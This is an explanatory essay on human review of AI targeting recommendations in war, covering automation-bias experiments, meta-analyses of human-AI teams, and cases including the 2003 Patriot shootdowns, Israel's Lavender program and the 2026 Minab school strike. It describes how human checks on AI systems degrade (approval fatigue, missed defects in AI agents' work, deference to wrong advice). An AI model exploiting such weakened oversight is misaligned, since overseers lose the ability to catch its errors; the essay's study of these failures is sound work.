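Shared records cause the same problem. If the machine flagged a house because a database lists it as a militant's, and the reviewer confirms the strike by checking the same database, the review can't reveal a mistake in that entry. A useful reviewer needs the video or intercepts behind the recommendation, and preferably some evidence the machine didn't have.

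The reviewer also needs time. Spending ten minutes on each of the 488 flagged people would take 81 hours. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 targets a day, the rate the journalist Katrina Manson reported for Maven, would take more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

### When people give way

Reviewers may accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. A reviewer with a strong automation bias ends up like the one who approves 96%, while a reviewer with algorithm aversion lets real combatants go.

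Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how easily a machine could change people's minds in a simulated drone mission. Volunteers saw eight grey photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or ally. One photograph then came back without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer kept or changed the answer and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told volunteers that it could be wrong, but nobody told them that its opinions were random.

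In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a screen. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, which 423 people did online, they reversed 67.3%, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. This can happen because, when people are usually right, a robot that disagrees with them at random will usually be wrong when it disagrees. Someone in the second experiment who switched to the robot's answer every time would have scored about 35%.

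These drops in accuracy apply only to the trials in which the robot disagreed, about half of them. *Study* (2024), UC Merced's press release, omits this when it reports that the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50%. People almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed, so their accuracy over all the trials in the first experiment probably fell to about 63%.

Holbrook and colleagues caution that they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets. It was mostly a test of memory, and the volunteers had no evidence to look at again. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. That belief gave them good reason to change their minds, and if the robot had been right 90% of the time, deferring to it would have raised their scores. The experiments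 are good evidence that unsure people defer readily, but they can't show how often deference would kill civilians in a real operation.

Volunteers were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", which is mildly encouraging for human review. But the researchers had reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children, and soldiers who had just lost friends might show the opposite tendency.

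Experts can also accept a machine's wrong suggestion when they have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would probably soon drop a product with that many errors, so these figures don't predict everyday practice, but they show that skill and a clear view of the image don't fully protect against wrong suggestions.

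### Aeroplanes, the public and cadets

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military AI, used a task closer to targeting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to look at an aeroplane for seven or ten seconds and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The participants then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

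Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as algorithm aversion in the first group, automation bias in the second and better-judged use in the third. That goes a little beyond what they measured, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants changed their answers most often when a well-tested human analyst disagreed with them, so an army that replaced the software with a second analyst would still have to worry about deference.

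In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516), and the comparison group did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592).

Both percentages cover only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the answer. The totals match the number of all such rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also estimate the rates for only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. In those rounds, cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These error rates are twice as high as the first pair, but the cadets'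 relative advantage is about the same.

The researchers also counted rejections of correct advice in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These figures are a poor measure of algorithm aversion because they include every case in which someone received correct advice and kept their first answer. Judging by the totals, many of those first answers were already correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

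The public was surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people first used AI chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because the aeroplane task doesn't depend on technical knowledge, but people's trust in AI may well have changed. The cadets were also volunteers from one American academy, while the public came from nine countries, so the study can't establish that military training caused the difference between the groups.

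A person who ignored all advice would show no automation bias, so a low rate of it doesn't prove good judgment. Better evidence of the cadets' judgment is that they changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training. For the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets seem to have considered how reliable the adviser was likely to be.

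### Is the pair better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that compared people, machines and the two together on medical images, fake reviews and many other tasks. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

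People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, as approving a strike does.

The average combines two kinds of case with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while those who are bad at it overrule the machine in the wrong cases.

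*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar result in a test of lie detection. People advised by a model with 90% accuracy scored only 76%, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. People advised by a much weaker model scored 57%, which was not significantly better than the model alone.

Generative AI hasn't changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 newer papers on systems such as chatbots. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples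 of only 30 papers at each stage. But the result agrees with the 2024 analysis, in which people did that work and which drew on almost entirely different studies.

This suggests that a human check on targeting will probably help while people are better than the software, as the American analysts were in the 2024 comparison with Maven. If software overtakes them, giving a person the final say is likely to lower accuracy. But the results of the pooled experiments vary widely, and few of the experiments resemble a strike.

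Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for a check meant mainly to protect civilians. Adding the independent reviewer lowers the machine's accuracy on a balanced test from 97% to 89%, because the reviewer rejects many real combatants. This would count as a loss in a meta-analysis, even though the number of civilians struck in the town falls from 294 to 3.

### Why a better machine can have a worse checker

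Let F be the number of civilians whom the machine wrongly flags and m the share of them whom the reviewer wrongly approves. The number of wrongful strikes is then:

Wrongful strikes = F × m

If engineers cut the number of civilians a machine wrongly flags to a third, strikes still hit more civilians if the share of those mistakes that the reviewer approves more than triples. Suppose a machine wrongly flags 294 civilians and a careful reviewer approves 10% of them, so 29 are struck. Engineers then improve the machine until it wrongly flags only 98. Because the reviewer now sees mistakes much less often, they pay less attention and approve 60% of them, so 59 are struck. The better machine strikes twice as many civilians with review, though it would strike only a third as many without it.

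One reason m may rise is that people are bad at spotting rare things. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, notes that inspectors miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that the pay needed to keep a supervisor vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. A reviewer who has agreed with the machine two hundred times in a row has learned, correctly, that careful checking rarely changes the decision.

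If a machine is nearly always right, people also trust it too much when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Seeing a recent failure seems to help people deal with a machine's errors, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. Right after a visible failure, they dealt with 12 of 24 defects. If the agent completed one task correctly in between, they dealt with 1 of 11. These numbers are small, so chance could explain part of the gap. Participants were also often very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of the previous round didn't make them less so.

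Reviewers may lose their skill as well as their attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine takes over more of the work, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her point to people who supervise AI agents. It describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. It is a position paper about office software and programming, and people probably take more care when approving a killing than when approving a change to a file. It is less clear whether they still do after hundreds of approvals in a week.

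As a machine improves, its remaining mistakes may also become harder for a human reviewer to catch. The errors that engineers can remove most easily, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank in daylight, are ones any reviewer would have caught. The civilians an improved machine still flags will tend to be those who look like combatants to everyone.

A reviewer who can only approve or refuse the machine's targets can't add a civilian to the list, and so can't directly cause more wrongful strikes than the machine would alone. But a commander who believes the reviewer will catch errors may set a lower threshold for selecting targets, or use the machine in a town where he would not have let it act alone. If the machine also produces more targets, greater accuracy may not make up for the larger number. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while its error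 rate halves, so that harmful approvals rise by half.

### Keeping the second opinion separate

The simplest protection is to record the reviewer's judgment before revealing the machine's. Holbrook's volunteers and the West Point cadets both answered first, but the researchers then let them change their minds. An army could instead require the reviewer's first answer to match the machine's before a strike. That rule would prevent the machine's answer from swaying the reviewer toward a strike, but it wouldn't help if the same bad intelligence had led both to the wrong answer.

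Such a rule takes more time and loses some targets, because the reviewer has to work through the evidence from the beginning. An army might therefore want to use the reviewer only for the cases where the machine is least certain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence. Help from the model raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it had answered correctly. On those it had answered wrongly, the gain of 5.3 points was too small to distinguish from chance, and people who were shown the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. So sending doubtful cases to a person works poorly if the person also sees the machine's answer.

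Better displays do not necessarily make human checks more accurate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a screen for checking an AI agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A faster check may still be useful in war, but the extra confidence could do harm.

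Fatigue can produce misplaced confidence too. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that marks possible underwater threats. The software didn't help people detect or classify threats at the times of day when they were most alert. With the software, their detection didn't get worse when they were tired, so it may be of some use on a night watch, but tired people were more confident in their false alarms.

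Dividing the work between a person and an AI looks more promising than asking both the same question. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs that handled different parts of a task tended to do better, although the researchers call this finding exploratory. For a strike, each could do a check that the other does badly. The software could compare the target with the no-strike list, which headquarters failed to do at Kunduz, and an analyst could ask whether the informant had a grudge.

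An army could also test its reviewers by secretly adding known civilians to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve as targets. The reviewer who approves 96% of everything would approve about 96 of every hundred planted civilians, and a truly independent one would approve about one. For the test to be accurate, the planted cases have to resemble the mistakes the machine makes, and an army can collect those only by investigating its own strikes.

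## What happened when people relied on targeting software in war?

The volunteers in those experiments knew nobody would die if they accepted a bad suggestion. Soldiers have accepted bad suggestions too, and three cases have enough public information to show roughly what the software did and how people used it. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. Israeli officers reportedly used a program called Lavender to choose targets in Gaza from 2023. In February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, that a military database still listed as a naval facility. The evidence is best for the Patriots because official reviewers published their findings.

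### Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery's radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object by features such as speed, height and direction. The crew then sees a symbol for that type of threat. The computer either fires by itself or waits for someone to order the launch, depending on the mode the crew has chosen.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On the screen it seemed to be coming straight at the battery. The radar's friend-or-foe query got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men on the jet.

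Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry in 2004. The computer's criteria for this kind of missile covered models from all over the world, although the crew only needed to worry about those Iraq might have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and knew too little about the aircraft around them. Their training had covered general types of threat but not false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course, though waiting would have been the wrong choice if the missile had been real.

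The next day an American F-16 pilot took a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt.

Paul Scharre describes the second shootdown in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the computer couldn't fire them. On 2 April a computer displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because nearby Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a decision on whether to fire. But the computer was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

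The Defense Science Board found in 2005 that the Patriot batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have made sense under the heavy missile attacks the Army expected, but most of the aircraft over Iraq were friendly. The board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that control on paper is not enough, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

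The software made the first mistake in both shootdowns. But people had chosen its criteria, sent a battery to war without its communications equipment and taught crews not to question what the screen showed. Most of the responsibility seems to lie with the Army, which decided how crews would use the computer, rather than with the crew who had a minute to overrule it.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army's Lavender software had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, the two main armed groups in Gaza. The army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample and found it 90% accurate.

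The 10% error rate quoted from this report is the share of listed men who did not belong on the list. If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly listed. If Gaza had about half a million adult male civilians, the false-positive rate, meaning the share of those civilians who were wrongly listed, would be about 0.7%. Both figures are accurate only if the staff who checked the sample correctly judged who was a militant, and nobody outside the army has seen how they checked.

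One officer told the reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said they mainly checked that the target was a man, which would not catch any man whom Lavender had wrongly listed. Another officer defended the practice, saying that junior militants weren't worth much time in wartime, so the software's margin of error was acceptable.

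Careful review would have taken a lot of work, but it was possible. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 names comes to about 6,200 hours, which 20 analysts working eight-hour days could finish in 39 days. The officers said their superiors pressed them for more targets, quickly. If they are right, the army was short of time mainly because it had decided to strike at that pace.

Nobody has published how many people died in strikes that began with Lavender, and the 10% figure would be a poor guide to that number. Some of the officers said that the army preferred to attack junior militants at home, often with unguided bombs that destroyed the whole building. Two said that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one such man. A misidentification could therefore kill a whole household, but a strike on a correctly identified man could also kill his family, and those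 deaths were foreseen civilian harm.

The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied that the database was a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

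Both sides could be partly right, because the directives may require an independent examination and an officer under pressure may still have spent only 20 seconds on it. The accounts conflict more directly over the purpose of Lavender's output. If Lavender was meant only to gather information about people, officers who treated its output as a target list were misusing it, and the wrongful strikes that followed would be human errors. If commanders had approved its use as a target list, the officers were doing what the army wanted.

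A later Washington Post account emphasized the confidence levels that commanders chose. A lower threshold puts more civilians on the list, so if that account is right, the 10% figure applies to only one setting. Nobody has shown that commanders kept to that setting when they ran short of targets. The evidence is still mostly anonymous testimony and a military denial. Records of individual strikes would settle much of the dispute, but Israel hasn't released them.

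### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating the school from the compound was built between 2013 and 2016, Military Times reported. The school had a website and posted on social media.

The fullest account of how the Iranian school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times republished as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected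 to the main targeting database.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier newspaper report, explains why such a note could go unread. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office warned of its problems in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

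According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the pitch and painted walls, which were already there in 2019, seven years before the strike. The images may have been older or less sharp than reported, or someone may have looked at a walled-off building with a playground and still taken it for a naval facility. If someone did misread the images, newer ones alone might not have helped.

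By late February 2026, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike against Iran. Negotiations had collapsed shortly before, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. They entered the Minab site and other candidates into Maven, which Palantir now builds and which combines more than 150 data sources. The site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of that work to minutes.

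Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target. Confidence that it was military stayed high throughout, The New Indian Express reported. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had recently cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. A review by the team was routine but not compulsory, and no one from the team looked at the site. Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is also optional, and The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether anyone had started it for Minab.

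The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model built into Maven, is disputed. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab site.

On 28 February two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A November report by the Spanish news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 in all. Early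 figures were higher. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165, and Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults. Other sources give 168 as the total, so the figure for children may actually be a count of all the dead. The two most detailed counts, 156 and 157, are probably closest.

### Did the software make the Minab strike more likely?

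Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists years in advance. The military keeps fixed sites like the Guards' compound on file for decades, whereas it mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school on the internet.

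His sources were right about the old record, as far as anyone can tell. But much of the article describes what reviewers would normally have done, because few details of this strike were public. The claim about AI concerns software that someone could have set up to look for schools, whereas the planners' software recommended the site.

In Bloomberg's September account, sources also said that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people who know the contracts agreed that the data is mainly the government's responsibility, but said that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract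 doesn't promise.

In October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News, "The Bloomberg reporting is wrong." He said human error was the likely cause but cautioned people to wait for the final investigation. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* reported his remarks alongside news of the company's share price, which shows that Palantir had a financial stake in the matter.

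In the same interview Sankar said that work that used to take 50 people two weeks now takes one person four hours. If those people worked 40-hour weeks, 4,000 hours of labour became four. Most of the lost hours were probably clerical and would not have revealed a football pitch, but some of them gave people a chance to notice that something was wrong. Palantir's best defence is that the slower process had already failed, since the building had passed several reviews in earlier years, when the staff had more time.

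Software could also have caught the mistake. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags contradictions, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. The claim comes from an unnamed source and concerns the company's own fix, but it suggests that engineers could have built the check that was missing in February if anyone had asked for it.

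Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior American commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. If the story is true, this would be the opposite of trusting a machine too much. Press TV's version needs caution because it is Iran's state broadcaster and its headline describes three strikes, while the UN mission and Bloomberg's sources describe two missiles.

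### What the Pentagon has not published

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. Central Command received the investigation's findings in April, according to Egypt Independent, and an official said the delay since then was due to a need to look further into failures that went back years. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, connected the strike to American forces before the House of Representatives. There was still no official account in July, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press reconstruction of the attack.

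The most recent official findings are in the UN mission's September report. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime because the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, a failure it said "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require, and as far as is publicly known, the mission had no access to what American staff saw on their screens. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

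In October the congressman Jason Crow asked when the Pentagon would release its conclusions, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. On 27 November ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not released them and that the US government had not acknowledged responsibility. That week a court in Tehran held the first hearing in a civil case brought by victims' families.

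The public therefore still doesn't know what Maven displayed about the site, who gave the final approval or whether anyone vetted the intelligence. It also doesn't know how many of the other targets struck that day came from records just as old.

### Approval without the means to refuse

People approved the attacks on the Tornado and the school, and according to the officers, a person approved each of Lavender's targets. The F/A-18 is the exception, because the officer who readied the launchers didn't mean to fire. But a person who approves a strike can do little to prevent a mistake without time to check the target, information that would reveal the mistake and the authority to stop the strike.

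The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had only a minute to decide and a poor picture of the sky. The officers who checked Lavender's names had only seconds because their commanders wanted a fast pace. At Minab, the knowledge and authority needed to stop the attack were spread across different people. The analyst who had seen the changes had no part in the attack, no one asked the civilian-harm staff, who might have raised questions about the building, to look at it, and the commanders who could have removed it from the list saw an entry that showed no uncertainty.

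More time would have saved the school only if somebody had used it to gather new evidence, such as a fresh satellite picture or an internet search. That may be fairly easy to arrange, because the attack was planned and the school wasn't moving. The Patriot crews could not have had more time against a real missile, so the useful changes for them were tighter criteria and a working data link before the battle.

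### Why it is hard to say whose error it was

Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but whether the strike was a human error or a machine error would still depend on how one assigns the mistake.

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes with targeting software and 40 of them hit the wrong target. In 20 cases, someone had left an outdated record uncorrected, the software recommended the target based on that record, and a reviewer approved the strike. In 15, the records were right, but the software misread them and a reviewer approved the strike. In the other five, the software recommended the right building, but the crew attacked the one next door.

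| Who gets the blame for each wrongful strike | Human errors | Machine errors |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever made the first mistake | 25 | 15 |
| Whoever approved or fired | 40 | 0 |
| The software, whenever it recommended the wrong target | 5 | 35 |

The machine's error rate in this invented army is somewhere between 0% and 3.5%, and the human rate is between 0.5% and 4%. Nobody has to lie to get any of these figures. The March account of Minab blames whoever made the first mistake, Petraeus's remark looks to whoever approved, and a headline about an "AI kill chain" comes closer to blaming the software. (Who deserves moral blame is a further question, which counting can't answer.)

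Asking what would have prevented each strike doesn't divide the mistakes neatly either. Each of the 20 strikes that began with an old record might not have happened if someone had updated the record, if the software had checked for contradictions, or if the reviewer had ordered a new picture. Crediting each fix with all 20 would count the same strikes three times, for a total of 60.

This affects the comparison between human and machine error rates, on which the whole argument about automation depends. Modern records of "human" error already include software's mistakes. Lieutenant White's death presumably counts towards the friendly-fire share of American casualties in the 2003 invasion, a figure that people cite to show how often soldiers misidentify one another, yet it resulted from a computer's false report of a missile. Records of "machine" error also include the effects of people's decisions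 about thresholds, old data and how long to look. According to an American think tank's review of Israel's 2021 war in Gaza, a different Israeli program, which proposes buildings as targets, had plenty of data on targets but little on non-targets, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence on places they rejected. If that program flags an innocent building, a tester would record a machine error, even though it began with the analysts' decision to discard that intelligence.

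It is more useful to compare the same army's overall error rate on similar missions with and without the software. In the invented example, the force's error rate is 4% whichever rule one uses. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with the American strikes on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and on a family in Kabul in 2021. Both of those strikes happened before the military relied on Maven on anything like its present scale, which supports her view that the institution is to blame.

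Even that comparison is difficult, because the software changes how many sites the military strikes. Without Maven, Central Command might have struck a few hundred sites on the first day instead of more than 1,000. Minab might then have been far enough down the list for someone to check it, or it might have been hit anyway. The military also cut its civilian-harm staff in the same months that it expanded Maven, so a worse record in 2026 could be due to either change.

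Khan and Gopal visited sites of coalition air strikes in Iraq, and their survey suggested an error rate of about 10%. Nobody has done the same for the targets in Iran. If the school were the only mistake among the first day's 1,000 or more targets there, the error rate would be at most 0.1%.

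## If a machine makes fewer mistakes, is there a duty to use it?

Suppose an army agrees on how to count mistakes and finds that its crews strike the wrong target 10% of the time, while an autonomous weapon would do so 6% of the time on the same missions. At 1,000 strikes a year, the crews would make 100 mistaken strikes and the weapon 60. Each year of delay in using the weapon would therefore add 40 mistaken strikes, and a treaty that delayed it for ten years would add 400.

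These rates are invented, and whether a real weapon could reach 6% depends on the task and on how fast conditions change. But the calculation shows why some people think a ban on autonomous weapons could cause civilian deaths.

### The humanitarian case

Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, writes that proponents of autonomous weapons promise better performance, less collateral harm to civilians and less suffering. The best-known version of this argument comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He requires only that a machine follow the law of war better than soldiers do, not perfectly, and without becoming less effective militarily.

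Arkin thinks soldiers set a low standard for machines to beat, because nobody copes well with the conditions of war. Soldiers are frightened and angry, and they see what they expect to see, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A machine has no fear or anger and doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in uncertain cases. It could also combine information from many sensors and report soldiers' crimes.

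His evidence about soldiers comes largely from the US Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq. Wood's *The Problem with Killer Robots* lists more of its results. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels. This is good evidence that soldiers mistreat civilians, but weaker evidence that they mistake civilians for fighters, which a machine might still do even if it never abused anyone.

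Arkin writes that there might be a "moral imperative" to use machines if they did better overall. He points out that the campaign group Human Rights Watch has described a similar imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities, and he thinks its call to ban autonomous weapons contradicts this. It would if the group shared his view of what machines can do, but in 2012 it argued that fully autonomous weapons could not follow the law at all, so the dispute is mostly about the machines' abilities.

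Benjamin Wittes, who edits the national security law website Lawfare, attacked Human Rights Watch's certainty about autonomous weapons in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (2012). He argued that a total ban would amount to "preserving a minimum level of human error in targeting". A ban makes sense only if machines would be worse in every situation, and he gave examples where that seems unlikely, such as a weapon that hunts enemy submarines and would meet very few civilian vessels that look like its targets. His comparison with a robot that sorts coloured pills without mistakes is much less convincing, because human targets, unlike pills, can disguise themselves. Wittes says he doesn't know whether machines will protect civilians better than people, so his argument against banning the weapons in advance doesn't give a reason to deploy them.

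David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, is more confident in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He expects automatic target recognition to reduce misidentification, partly because software doesn't suffer from hunger, stress or lack of sleep. He adds that more accurate weapons need less explosive. When he commanded the patrols over northern Iraq, he ordered crews to drop bombs without explosive on air-defence weapons that Iraq had placed near protected sites. His example shows that accuracy can make an attack lawful, although people chose those targets. Deptula also argues that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because, by definition, they select targets, but this argument fails because a weapon can select targets badly.

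*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022, goes furthest, arguing that a state is "obligated to deploy" an autonomous weapon once it merely matches the average performance of systems with a human in the loop, such as drones. A weapon with the same error rate wouldn't spare any more civilians. The benefit would go to the attacker's own troops, who would face less psychological harm and less guilt. These benefits matter, but an argument based on them is about what an army owes its soldiers.

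### Is it fair to the people at risk?

Many philosophers don't accept that a policy is right just because fewer people die. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without relying on that idea. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times higher for the remaining million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The second policy seems wrong despite the lower total, because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others.

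Autonomous weapons might seem to shift risk from soldiers to civilians, because the attacker's soldiers leave the battlefield while civilians on the other side face a new danger they never agreed to.

Simpson and Müller reply that those civilians are already in a war. If a force that includes the machines is less likely to kill them wrongly than an all-human force, the civilians are safer too, even though the soldiers gain more. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

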